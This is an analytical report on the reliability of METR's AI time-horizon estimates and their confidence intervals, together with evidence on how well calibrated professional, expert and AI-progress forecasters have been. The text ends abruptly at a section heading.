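METR estimated a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, with an interval of 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. Thomas Kwa, one of the original study's main authors, wrote in a January 2026 note for METR that, as far as he knew, the true figure could be 3.5 or 6.5 hours. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports an estimate of about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, with an interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, doesn't take the 12 hours literally. For Claude Mythos Preview, METR gave only a minimum of 16 hours, with an interval of 8.5 to 55 hours.

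### Why the intervals widen for the strongest models

METR needs tasks both shorter and longer than a model's horizon to find where its success rate drops below 50%. It has plenty of both for a model with a one-hour horizon, but few tasks are longer than 12 hours. The upper end of the interval for a model with a 12-hour horizon therefore depends on extending the curve beyond the longest task. For Opus 4.6, that upper end is 66 hours, more than twice the length of the longest task in the suite.

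A shallow curve widens the range further. Suppose the horizon were estimated from only 20 independent 16-hour tasks, of which the model solves nine. The Wilson interval for its success rate is about 26% to 66%. If the slope is known to be 1, the horizon is between about 5.6 and 31 hours. If the slope is 0.6, the range is about 2.8 to 48 hours. In practice, shorter tasks narrow the range, but a strong model solves most of them, so they provide little information about where it starts to fail.

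Adding long tasks helps narrow the interval. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) increased the number of tasks of at least 8 hours from 14 to 31, and the upper end of Opus 4.5's interval fell from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times. But models improved faster than METR could add tasks. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) described the enlarged suite as nearly saturated, and since May METR has warned on its results page that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

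In June, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks to get a quick upper bound on the model's abilities. It could not find one, so the method no longer gives an upper bound for the models where one matters most. METR judged that Mythos 5 was probably unable to automate research projects lasting several weeks, but this judgment relied partly on earlier trends and on information from Anthropic.

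### What the bootstrap leaves out

If the calculation itself is wrong, every resample repeats the error. A March 2026 note by Alexander Barry for METR estimated the size of several such errors:

| Source of error | Effect on 50% horizons |
|---|---|
| Shape of the curve | Reasonable alternatives lower recent estimates by up to 35% |
| A mistake in the fitting procedure | Correcting it lowered recent estimates by up to 20% |
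| Leaving out public tasks | Usually a change of 5% to 10%, but a fall of 40% for Opus 4.6 |
| Noise in human times | Correcting for it might lower the strongest models' estimates by about 30%, though anything from 0% to 60% is possible |

The mistake was in the regularisation, a penalty that keeps a fitted curve from becoming too extreme. METR penalised steep slopes, which made every curve slightly too shallow and raised the 50% horizons of the strongest models. METR corrected the mistake on March 3, 2026, eleven days after publishing its first estimate for Opus 4.6. The 12-hour figure includes the correction.

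The shape of the curve matters because a logistic curve predicts almost certain success on very short tasks. Models occasionally fail these tasks, which flattens the fitted curve. Barry changed Opus 4.6's results so that it succeeded on every task under 15 minutes. This made the curve steeper, which lowered the model's 50% horizon from 12 hours to 9 even though its results had improved, and nearly doubled its 80% horizon.

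About 15% of the tasks are public, so a model might have seen them in training. Excluding them lowers Opus 4.6's horizon from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Nearly all of the drop comes from RE-Bench, a set of five machine-learning research tasks. Opus 4.6 always succeeded on one of these, which Opus 4.5 had never done. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and Opus 4.6 seems to be unusually good at this kind of optimisation problem. Barry's explanation is that a handful of tasks can change the estimate a lot. That is plausible, and it means the 40% drop is partly the kind of error the bootstrap already covers.

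The human times are noisy too. Barry estimated that 80% of individual attempts fall within about a factor of 3 of a task's true length, and 80% of expert estimates within a factor of 4. The tasks METR lists as longest will tend to be ones whose length it overestimated, so a model that solves them gets credit for longer tasks than it actually solved.

To estimate the effect, Barry added more noise to the task lengths, measured how much the horizon rose, and extrapolated back to zero noise. This lowered Opus 4.6's horizon by 36%, to 7 hours 38 minutes. The method is rough, since in the simulations, adding about as much noise as the data already contain raised the horizon by anywhere from 0% to 150%. A simpler check, which capped every task's length at 8 hours, lowered recent horizons by only 10% to 15%.

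Barry concluded that reasonable choices generally leave the estimates inside METR's intervals, and that the choice of tasks is still the largest source of uncertainty. Each change alone does leave the estimate inside the interval, but most of them lower it, so their effects can add up. With only private tasks and the correction for noise, the standard curve gives Opus 4.6 a horizon of 5 hours 20 minutes, and two alternative curves give 5 hours 13 minutes and 5 hours 9 minutes. The published interval starts at 5.3 hours, or about 5 hours 18 minutes, so if both changes are justified, the better estimate is either just inside the interval or just below it.

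### Reanalyses by outsiders

*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, published in October 2026 by two Berkeley statisticians, Drew Nguyen and William Fithian, questions the assumption that each doubling of the time a human needs for a task makes the task harder by the same amount. They refitted the data for 26 AI models, using one flexible curve for all the models to convert human time into difficulty. Difficulty hardly changed between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks. Raising a model's horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

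Nguyen and Fithian tested their curves on task families that they had left out of the fitting. On all 12 of their measures, the new curves predicted success better on average than a logistic curve with one slope for all models. That logistic curve did better than METR's original method on 11 of the 12. The estimates changed most for six models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, and some of the new estimates fell outside METR's 95% intervals. For the strongest models, the curves nearly coincided. But Nguyen and Fithian warn that difficulty could flatten out again, or rise steeply, among tasks longer than the current ones.

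They also found that a model's attempts at the same task had identical outcomes in 83% of cases, compared with the roughly 60% expected if the attempts were independent. METR's bootstrap largely accounts for this correlation, because it draws whole families and tasks before attempts.

*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), published in November, focused on the human times. Including their random uncertainty widened the models' intervals by only 14%. A systematic error would have a much larger effect. If METR's human times were all off by as much as one person's time typically differs from another's, the horizons would move by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

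Failed human attempts are one possible source of systematic error. If somebody gives up on a task after six hours, the task probably takes longer than six hours, but METR averages only the times from successful attempts. Accounting for the failures raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. For Opus 4.6, an increase of that size would raise the horizon from 12 hours to about 15 to 18. Kwa's note defends leaving the failures out, because people often failed for reasons unrelated to the task's length.

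Barry's correction for noise lowers the horizons and ErnestScribbler's correction for failures raises them, so the published estimates are not necessarily too high. METR would need more successful human attempts on the long tasks to determine which effect is larger.

### First intervals and re-estimates

When METR enlarged its suite in January 2026, it estimated the horizons of 14 models again. Its comparison gives both estimates for seven of them, in minutes:

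| Model | First estimate and 95% interval | Later estimate | Inside first interval? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 5.4 (2.5 to 10.3) | 3.5 | Yes |
| GPT-4 (November 2023) | 8.5 (4.0 to 16.1) | 3.6 | No |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 (28 to 94) | 60 | Yes |
| Claude Opus 4 | 86 (44 to 144) | 101 | Yes |
| o3 | 94 (48 to 165) | 121 | Yes |
| GPT-5 | 138 (68 to 281) | 214 | Yes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 (110 to 1,268) | 320 | Yes |

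Six of the seven later estimates fell inside the model's first interval. The seventh fell just outside, and both of that model's estimates lie in the range where Nguyen and Fithian found that the time humans take on a task only weakly predicts its difficulty. In that range, a slight change in a model's success rate can shift its estimated horizon substantially.

This was a lenient check, however, because the two suites share most of their tasks. METR kept 155 of the original 170, revising 53 of them, and added 73. Treating the horizon as a simple average over tasks shows the effect of this overlap. If two suites of equal size had no tasks in common, a correct 95% interval from one would contain the estimate from the other only about 83% of the time, because the second estimate has its own sampling error. With METR's overlap, a correct interval would contain the later estimate more than 99%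 of the time, and an interval half as wide as it should be would still contain it about 88% of the time. Counting the revised tasks as new lowers the last two figures to 97% and 71%.

Six out of seven is 86%, about what intervals half the correct width would produce. But the seven results don't show that the intervals are too narrow either. The same new tasks affected every model, so the comparison is closer to a single test of the change in the suite than to seven independent tests of the intervals. The estimates for both versions of GPT-4 went down and those for all five newer models went up, which fits METR's explanation that the added tasks have a slightly different distribution of difficulty.

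Both sets of estimates also contained the regularisation mistake, which METR fixed five weeks later. They used the same kind of curve and, for most of the shared tasks, the same human times. Comparing the two sets can't reveal an error they share.

METR also ran five models on the original tasks with both its old testing software and the new software that replaced it. GPT-4o's horizon fell from 9.2 to 6.0 minutes, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's rose from 122 to 164 minutes. All the results stayed within the original intervals, but this was an even easier check for the intervals to pass because, as METR points out, they account for a change of tasks and so are too wide for a rerun on the same ones.

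The interval for the growth trend came closer to missing the later estimate. The first suite implied that horizons had doubled every 165 days since 2023, with an interval of 129 to 211 days. The enlarged suite gave 131 days, just inside the interval. METR noted that the interval describes the results an entirely new set of tasks might give, so a later estimate inside it is weak support for the interval when the two suites share so many tasks.

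*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 20, 2026) presented METR's newest evaluations. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update added more open-ended work and tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than the earlier ones. Models did worse on tasks that required judgement. In one such task, they designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff considered useful.

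Measuring Opus 4.6 or Mythos Preview on much longer tasks would test the upper ends of their intervals far better than the January comparison could. But if a new estimate fell outside an old interval, that might be because the newer tasks measure a somewhat different ability. An interval computed from tasks that a program can grade doesn't account for a switch to tasks that require judgement.

### What the critics dispute

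Moss (2026), in *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, argues that METR's 80% horizons are about ten times too long. Tasks of the same length vary a lot in difficulty. According to Moss, METR's method describes a task of typical difficulty, but the hard tasks lower the true 80% horizon. Moss also says that the intervals in this analysis are too narrow because they treat the human times as known.

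The later evidence mostly goes against a tenfold error. METR fits its curve to easy and hard tasks together, so the curve already reflects some of the variation in difficulty. One of Nguyen and Fithian's statistical models includes differences in difficulty between tasks of the same length, and its curve for the strongest AI models nearly matched the logistic one. Barry's alternative curves for recent models raised the 80% horizon by up to 100%. Because reasonable methods can double the estimate, it needs a wider interval than the bootstrap gives.

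Other critics object to the tasks. Nathan Witkin, who wrote Transformer's *Against the METR graph*, rejects the defence that many other benchmarks show a similar trend. In a later reply on Transformer, he argues that many of those benchmarks also rely on guessed human times and unrealistic tasks, and that developers train heavily for all of them. Agreement between tests with the same faults is weak evidence that any of them is right, for much the same reason that METR's two overlapping suites are a weak check on each other.

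Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares horizons with data on how AI performs inside companies. At an 80% success rate, Naam's estimates of METR horizons were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. Naam extrapolated those estimates from another index of AI capabilities, so they cannot show that a published interval missed the true horizon. But they suggest that a horizon on METR's tasks is a poor guide to real research work.

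METR accepts much of this. Kwa's note lists ways that METR's tasks are cleaner and better defined than real work, and reports that horizons on visual computer tasks are 40 to 100 times shorter than on software tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world was about 2 minutes. Kwa also warns against caring whether a model is 10% or 20% above the previous best.

Kwa's main defence is that the study set out to measure growth over several orders of magnitude, and that errors in individual horizons hardly affect the slope. ErnestScribbler's results support this, since the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. But all those versions used the same tasks, and changing the tasks shortened the doubling time since 2023 by about 20%. A developer who has to decide about one model also needs to know that model's horizon, which a steady trend doesn't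 establish.

### What a stricter check would need

METR could run a better test with the data it already has. It could randomly split its task families in half, compute each model's interval from one half, and check whether the interval contains the estimate from the other. The halves would share no tasks, so correct intervals should contain that estimate about 83% of the time. This would show whether the bootstrap properly accounts for the choice of tasks with only about 40 families. It would not detect a poorly chosen curve or a systematic error in the human times, because either problem would affect both halves.

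Testing for those errors requires a second suite, whose builders first write down what population of tasks they are sampling and how they will choose them. METR acknowledges that it enlarged its own suite without rigid selection criteria. The second suite's tasks should come from new families and stay private. Some should take longer than the upper end of the interval being tested, which is 66 hours for Opus 4.6.

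People would have to complete those long tasks under timed conditions. METR had measured human times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of 8 hours or more. Four successful attempts at each of twenty 60-hour tasks would take 4,800 hours, or about 29 months of one person's working time, not counting failed attempts.

Models also have to remain available for later re-estimation. METR re-estimated only 14 of its 33 original models, partly because developers had withdrawn some of the others. Evaluators should also fix the curve, scaffold, token budget and treatment of cheating before they see any results, since the treatment of cheating alone moved GPT-5.6 Sol's horizon from 11 hours to 71.

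Finally, they should compare the new estimate with a prediction interval, which allows for sampling error in both suites. If the suites are equally informative, an interval that extends a factor of 2 either side of the estimate must widen to a factor of about 2.7. Measuring coverage would take several suites, each built by a different team, because an unusual set of tasks in one suite can shift every model's horizon in the same direction.

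## How often professional forecasters' intervals contain the outcome

METR's seven re-estimates are too few, and too closely linked, to show whether its intervals are calibrated. Economists have a much longer record. Since 1968, those at banks and forecasting firms have given probabilities for growth and inflation in the US Survey of Professional Forecasters, and each forecast can later be checked against official statistics. Capability evaluators have no comparable record, so the best evidence on whether to trust an expert's interval, and on how to correct it, comes mostly from other fields.

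An expert's interval can miss because its centre is wrong, as when an optimistic manager expects too much revenue, or because it is too narrow. Making intervals too narrow is called overprecision, which means being too sure of one's answer. Suppose the errors in forecasts of a retest score have a standard deviation of 10 points, so that a correct 80% interval extends 12.8 points either side. An unbiased forecaster who allows only 5 points either side will have 38% coverage and needs a wider interval. Another forecaster allows the full 12.8 points but predicts scores that are on average 12 points too low, which gives 53% coverage. Raising her forecasts by 12 points would restore 80% coverage at the same width. Without that correction, she would need about 20 points either side to reach 80%.

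### The Survey of Professional Forecasters

The survey divides the possible outcomes into bins, and each economist gives every bin a probability. One might put 55% on growth of 1% to 2%, 30% on 2% to 3%, and 15% elsewhere. Campbell and Moore, at the University of California, Berkeley, took the probability on the bin a forecaster thought most likely as the forecaster's confidence, and counted the forecast as correct if the outcome fell in that bin. They examined 16,559 forecasts, according to The Irish Times' *professional forecasters cant forecast* (2024). Average confidence was 53%, but the forecasters were correct only 23% of the time. When they were 100% confident, they were correct about two-thirds of the time.

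Optimism doesn't explain the gap. Psychology & Psychiatry Journal's *Study Results from University of California Berkeley Update Understanding of Psychology* (2024) reports that Campbell and Moore found little evidence of it. They explored one half of the data, used the other half for validation, and gave priority to results that held in both. More experienced forecasters were right more often but were also more confident, so experience didn't close the gap.

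To match the 23% hit rate, the forecasters' distributions would need to be roughly 2.5 times as wide, if errors are normally distributed and the most likely bin is centred on the forecast. Under these assumptions, a 53% probability means that the bin extends 0.72 stated standard deviations either side of the forecast, while a 23% hit rate means that it extends only 0.29 true standard deviations. The ratio 0.72/0.29 is about 2.5.

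The economists' overconfidence depended on how far ahead they were forecasting. In *Are Professional Forecasters Overconfident?* (Liberty Street Economics, 2024), Marco Del Negro of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York grouped the survey's forecasts from 1982 to 2022 by horizon. Del Negro estimated each economist's stated variance from the bins and divided the squared forecast error by it. This ratio should average 1 if forecasters know how uncertain they are. It averaged between 2 and 4 for forecasts of both growth and inflation one to two years ahead. For forecasts less than a year ahead it averaged below 1, so the economists were slightly more accurate than they thought.

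A variance ratio of two to four means intervals should be 1.4 to 2 times as wide. If errors are normally distributed, uncorrected 80% intervals would contain the outcome between 48% and 64% of the time. The estimates are imprecise. The ratio was clearly above 1 only for growth more than six quarters ahead, and for inflation the 90% intervals around the ratio always included 1.

Some of the measured confidence also comes from the design of the questionnaire. In 2014 the survey halved the width of its bins for one measure of inflation, from 1 percentage point to 0.5. An economist with a fixed distribution in mind would have used twice as many bins, but the average number used rose only from four to five. Knüppel and Pavlova (2026), in *Survey Design and Professional Forecasters*, estimate that halving the bin width cut the stated standard deviation by about a third. Stated uncertainty about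 two other inflation measures, whose bins stayed the same, hardly changed.

The form doesn't explain everything, because Knüppel and Pavlova found that forecasters still stated too little uncertainty at longer horizons after adjusting for bin width. Their growth figures, excluding 2020, imply that stated standard deviations based on one-point bins should have been about 1.7 times as large at seven quarters ahead and about 0.9 times as large at one quarter ahead. Del Negro found the same pattern.

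### Finance executives and the stock market

*Managerial Miscalibration*, by Ben-David, Graham and Harvey, provides the clearest evidence on intervals themselves. Every quarter from June 2001 to March 2011, they asked finance executives, mostly chief financial officers of US companies, to predict the S&P 500's return over the next year. The executives also gave a low value that they thought the return had a 1-in-10 chance of falling below, and a high value that they thought it had a 1-in-10 chance of exceeding, which together form an 80% interval. Across more than 13,300 forecasts, the intervals contained the actual return 36.3% of the time. Even in the least volatile quarters, they contained it 59% of the time.

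Under a normal distribution centred on the forecast, with σ as the true standard deviation of the errors:

correct 80% interval = forecast ± 1.28σ

interval with 36.3% coverage = forecast ± 0.47σ

required widening = 1.28/0.47 ≈ 2.7

The executives' intervals were also narrow compared with the spread of historical returns. They were 14.5 points wide on average, while the middle 80% of historical one-year returns spans 42.2 points, 2.9 times as much. Only 3.4% of the executives gave an interval wider than 42.2 points. The executives lowered the bottom of their intervals in uncertain times, but not by enough, and their intervals contained the outcome least often in those periods.

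The 13,300 forecasts provide much less evidence than 13,300 independent forecasts would. They come from 40 surveys about one market, and the one-year forecast periods overlap, so a single crash can put the outcome outside nearly every interval in several surveys. But Ben-David and colleagues cite a Japanese study with 50 years of survey data that found similar overprecision among chief executives.

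Psychologists had found the same overconfidence in laboratory studies long before. *Overconfidence in probability distributions* (Soll, Palley and colleagues) reports that people's 90% intervals contain the truth as little as 50% of the time. Under a normal distribution, those intervals would need to be 2.4 times as wide to contain it 90% of the time.

### The geopolitical forecasting tournament

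The best counterexample comes from *Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition* (Moore, Swift and colleagues, 2017), which analysed 494,552 forecasts that 2,860 people made on 344 questions over three years. IARPA, a US intelligence research agency, sponsored the tournament and chose questions that were hard to call, such as whether the UN General Assembly would recognise a Palestinian state by a certain date. On average, the forecasters were 65.4% sure of the outcome they thought most likely, and they were right 63.3% of the time.

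That gap of 2 points is small compared with those in earlier research that Moore and colleagues cite. The gap averaged 9 points in a review of earlier studies and was 12 points in Philip Tetlock's long survey of political experts. Tetlock's experts were more than 20 points overconfident about long-term outcomes in their own fields.

The organisers designed the tournament to encourage good calibration. Forecasters had to give every possible outcome a probability, could update their answers at any time, and received regular feedback through the Brier score, a proper scoring rule based on squared error. The organisers randomly assigned forecasters to work alone or in online teams of about 15, with or without an hour of training. The training taught forecasters to check how often similar events had happened, average several opinions, use statistical models where appropriate, and watch for biases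 such as overconfidence.

| Group | Average confidence | Correct | Overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, no training | 64.9% | 60.7% | 4.3 points |
| Alone, training | 63.5% | 61.5% | 2.0 points |
| Team, no training | 65.8% | 62.9% | 2.8 points |
| Team, training | 64.3% | 63.6% | 0.7 points |

Training halved overconfidence among people working alone, and the effect lasted all year. Teamwork mainly improved accuracy, and its effect on overconfidence among untrained people was not statistically significant. Untrained people working alone were only 4.3 points overconfident, so neither training nor teamwork can explain most of the good calibration. Moore and colleagues suspect that clear scoring and prompt feedback were important, although forecasters with three years' experience were no better calibrated than those with one.

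This is encouraging for a scored contest but weaker evidence about intervals. The ends of an interval mark where outcomes become unlikely, and the tournament's forecasters were worst calibrated when they were nearly certain. Forecasts made with 95% confidence came true 90% of the time. Those made with complete certainty, 7.8% of the total, came true only 84% of the time. If the same error applied to intervals, outcomes would exceed a 95% upper limit 10% of the time, twice as often as they should.

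The questions also stayed open for only 114 days on average. Del Negro's economists were not overconfident at such short horizons either, so the tournament and the economic survey conflict less than their headline figures suggest. More recently, a study in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* covered about a million questions and contracts on four forecasting platforms. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) reports that collective forecasts generally matched how often events happened, but were systematically biased in some very important areas.

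### Asking differently and averaging

One remedy is to ask for probabilities over the full range of outcomes instead of two endpoints. Earlier research, which Hu and Simmons (2023) re-examined, suggested that this leads people to give wider intervals and sometimes eliminates overprecision. But economists in the Survey of Professional Forecasters fill in a full set of bins and are still too confident about the distant future, which is a reason to expect a smaller benefit. An organiser who uses bins should also test several widths, because bin width alone can change the stated uncertainty by a third.

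Averaging several people's forecasts makes the central estimate more accurate. *The Wisdom of the Crowd?* (Meyer, Mihaylov and colleagues, 2026) found that finance chiefs disagreed with one another about US growth roughly three times as much as professional forecasters did, and had larger individual errors, yet the two groups' average forecasts were about equally accurate. The error of the average fell as the crowd grew, with an elasticity of −0.17, so doubling the crowd cut the error by about 11%. If the forecasters' errors had been independent, doubling would have cut it by 29%. Averaging doesn't remove errors that everyone shares, so they limit the gain however large the crowd is.

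Averaging can also reduce accuracy if a few forecasts are wildly wrong. Cooke (2026), in *Wisdom/Madness of Crowds and Perils of Point Forecasts*, finds that experts' errors appear to have very fat tails, meaning extreme errors are much more common than under a normal distribution. In Cooke's simulations, averages of such forecasts may never stabilize as more experts are added. A median is safer because one extreme answer barely changes it.

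How the organiser combines the intervals also matters. Suppose two forecasters give 80% intervals of 20% to 30% and 40% to 50% for a retest score. Averaging the ends gives 30% to 40%, a range both forecasters consider unlikely. Averaging their probability distributions instead, assuming each is normal, gives an 80% interval of about 22% to 48%. The second method counts disagreement as uncertainty, because the variance of the combined distribution is the average of the forecasters' variances plus the variance between their central estimates.

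Knüppel and Pavlova's figures show how much combining forecasters' distributions can help. For growth seven quarters ahead, again leaving out 2020, the average individual variance was about 0.98 with one-point bins. Disagreement between forecasters adds 0.56, which brings the combined variance to 1.54, much closer to the average forecast's mean squared error of 2.37. The combined distribution would still need to be widened by a factor of √(2.37/1.54), or about 1.2, compared with 1.7 for individuals. But at one quarter ahead, where individuals already overstated their uncertainty, the combined distribution is more than twice as wide as it should be.

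### Widening by past errors

An organiser with a record of past intervals and outcomes can correct forecasters' intervals directly. For each past interval, she divides the distance from its midpoint to the outcome by half the interval's width. A ratio above 1 means the outcome fell outside the interval. She then applies the conformal method to these ratios.

Suppose a forecaster's nine ratios are 0.2, 0.4, 0.5, 0.7, 0.9, 1.3, 1.8, 2.4 and 3.5. Only five of the nine 80% intervals contained the outcome. To restore 80% coverage, the method uses the eighth smallest ratio, 2.4. If the forecaster's next interval is 20% to 35%, the organiser keeps the midpoint of 27.5% and multiplies the half-width of 7.5 points by 2.4. The new interval extends 18 points either side of the midpoint, from about 10% to 46%. The organiser should score the original interval before widening it, because a forecaster who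 expects the correction could otherwise narrow her interval in advance.

For the finance executives, such a factor estimated in calm conditions was too small in a crisis, even though the same people were forecasting the same index. Their coverage of 59% in the calmest quarters implies a factor of about 1.6. Applying that factor to all ten years would have raised coverage from 36% to only about 54%.

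### Applying an economic correction to AI tests

The records give quite different widening factors, all of which assume normal errors and no bias:

| Forecasts | Stated | Observed | Widening factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance executives, one year ahead | 80% | 36% | 2.7 |
| Finance executives, calmest quarters | 80% | 59% | 1.6 |
| Economists, most likely bin | 53% | 23% | 2.5 |
| Economists, one to two years ahead | Variance of 1 | Squared error of 2 to 4 | 1.4 to 2 |
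| Laboratory intervals, low end of results | 90% | 50% | 2.4 |
| Tournament, read as a one-sided limit | 95% | 90% | 1.3 |

The forecast horizon explains some of the variation. Predicting the result of a retest next month resembles the economists' short-term forecasts, for which the evidence doesn't support widening the intervals. Predicting the best score anyone will achieve within a year is closer to the forecasts whose intervals needed to be widened by a factor of about 2. But capability forecasters may face a new test each time, whereas economists forecast the same few quantities for decades.

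Capability errors also tend to run in one direction, because weak elicitation makes a first team's score too low. Campbell and Moore found little bias in economic forecasts, so it makes sense to widen those intervals on both sides. Suppose a forecaster overlooked weak elicitation and gave 20% to 35% for the retest. Widening her interval by a factor of 2.7 would make it about 7% to 48%. A competent second team would be unlikely to score as low as 7%, and the interval would still miss the 55% that the second team scored in the earlier example. She would need to move the interval up as well as widen it.

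The result of widening an interval also depends on the units. Suppose an 80% interval for a model's time horizon is 20 to 80 hours, which is one doubling either side of 40. Widening it by a factor of 2.7 in doublings gives about 6 to 260 hours. Widening it by the same factor in hours gives −31 to 131 hours, which includes impossible negative values.

Overprecision may be partly a stable trait of the forecaster, which would make individuals easier to correct. Ben-David and colleagues found that executives who were overprecise about the market were also overprecise about their own companies' projects. Li (2024) tested people on baseball forecasts, visual puzzles and guessing weights, and found that overprecision might be stable across tasks, depending on how the researcher asks. But different measures of overprecision agreed less than they should. An organiser could use results from another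 field to identify the forecasters most likely to be overprecise, but not to decide how much to correct their intervals.

For forecasts a year or more ahead, doubling the width of the intervals is a reasonable starting point until the organiser has her own record. If the forecasters' 80% intervals need to be widened by a factor of 2.7, doubling them gives about 66% coverage instead of 36%. If the intervals were already calibrated, doubling them gives 99% coverage and makes them much less informative. It would also raise the average penalty under the interval score by about 47%, roughly as much as leaving the executives' intervals uncorrected would.

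She would need a fair number of retests to replace that starting point. Even if the errors are independent and normally distributed, a factor estimated at 2 from nine retests has a 95% interval of about 1.4 to 3.7. With 20 retests, the interval is still about 1.5 to 2.9.

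## How well forecasts of AI progress have held up

The economists' record suggests doubling the width of year-ahead intervals until forecasters have a record of their own. Forecasts of AI progress are more relevant to capability evaluators, but only a few have known outcomes so far, and a single surprise can make several forecasts wrong at once. The misses may also be mostly in one direction, in which case an evaluator should shift her interval as well as widen it.

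### The 2022 tournament

Between June and October 2022, 169 superforecasters and domain experts took part in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. They answered 172 questions about threats such as AI, pandemics, nuclear war and climate change, and 38 of these had outcomes by mid-2025. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities they had put on four results that AI went on to achieve:

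| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (general knowledge) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Superforecasters averaged 9.7% and domain experts averaged 24.6%. The experts did better on these four questions, but the two groups were about equally accurate over all the resolved questions.

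Individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat two simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was more accurate by about one standard deviation, but there was still no evidence that it beat the trend rule. The institute explains that many questions concerned unlikely events or slow-moving quantities, which suit simple rules. Even so, an organiser who collects expert intervals should score a trend extrapolation alongside them.

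### A virology threshold dated to the 2030s

Three years is a long time in AI, so some of these errors may reflect distance more than poor judgement, but forecasters have also failed to anticipate progress that was only months away. For *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 leading generalist forecasters when AI would reach various capabilities. These included matching the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers troubleshooting laboratory experiments. Most participants expected this after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 matched that team by April 2025, within months of the survey.

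The experts' median estimate of the annual probability of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths was 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI matched the virologists. A developer who relied on the experts' forecast dates would have prepared for the higher risk at least five years late.

The forecasters' error was largely about what models could already do or would soon do. Running the test on the newest models before the survey would probably have corrected much of it. Widening everyone's intervals by a factor taken from economics would have been a poor substitute, because the forecasters needed to move their dates by years.

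### Closer forecasts for 2025

The best evidence for the forecasters comes from Epoch AI's review of a survey in which 421 people predicted AI progress during 2025. Most had some professional or academic experience in AI, and half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. The review compares their median forecasts with the best scores at the end of the year:

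| Benchmark | Score at the time of the survey | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software problems) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

The median forecasts for RE-Bench and FrontierMath were almost exactly right. OpenAI's o3 raised the best FrontierMath score to 24% after the survey opened, and the organisers then updated the reference figures, which gave forecasters some help. The recorded outcomes also contain some error. Epoch AI first recorded 66.3% for OSWorld and later corrected it to 72.6%, which doubled the forecast error.

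The 20-point miss on Cybench matters most here because cybersecurity is one of the capabilities developers test for danger. Epoch AI suggests two causes, based on the reasons a few dozen respondents gave. Some forecasters judged the tasks hard without extending the existing trend, and others expected companies to avoid publishing high scores that would bring scrutiny. The second error is about what companies would report rather than what models could do, so a retest by an independent team would avoid it.

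Respondents also predicted changes in the risk levels that OpenAI assigned to its models. They gave a 60% chance that the cybersecurity level would rise from low to medium, a 65% chance that the model autonomy level would do the same, and a 30% chance that the level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats would rise from medium to high. All three rose. If the probabilities were correct, this would happen about 12% of the time even if the three changes were independent, so the result is only weak evidence that the forecasts were wrong.

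An evaluator could try to build a conformal interval from these errors. On the four benchmarks scored in percentages, the median forecast was off by 0.7, 7.1, 12.6 and 20 points. With four errors, an 80% interval has to use the largest, so the interval for the next year-ahead forecast would be the median plus or minus 20 points. For a median of 50%, that gives 30% to 70%. Four errors are too few to give a finite 90% interval.

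### How often the intervals held

None of these reviews reports how often the forecasters' intervals contained the actual result. The tournament's probabilities give a rough estimate if each is read as the chance of a result at least that good by that date. A result given a probability below 10% then falls outside the 80% interval. By this count, the superforecasters' combined 80% intervals contained one of the four AI results, and the domain experts' contained three.

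The spread of forecasters' answers can be much too narrow to substitute for stated uncertainty intervals. In the wet-laboratory study, Parry and colleagues surveyed the forecasters again after telling them the trial's results. They asked what share of novices with language models would complete the core tasks if the trial were repeated in 2026, and the middle half of the answers fell between 6% and 7.5%. With about 77 novices in the group and a true success rate of 7%, chance alone would give the observed rate a standard deviation of 2.9 points. A 50% prediction interval would therefore be about 4 points wide even if everyone knew the true rate. The middle half of the answers spanned only 1.5 points because the forecasters agreed about the most likely result, but their agreement is little guide to how far the actual result might fall from it.

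The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel should eventually supply better data. It has surveyed more than 300 experts, 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public since June 2025, but many of its questions concern 2030 or 2040. Its question about the longest 80% time horizon by the end of 2026 will resolve within weeks, but it will be a poor test of foresight because METR published a result close to the median forecasts before the survey closed.

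### Cotra's range for the end of 2026

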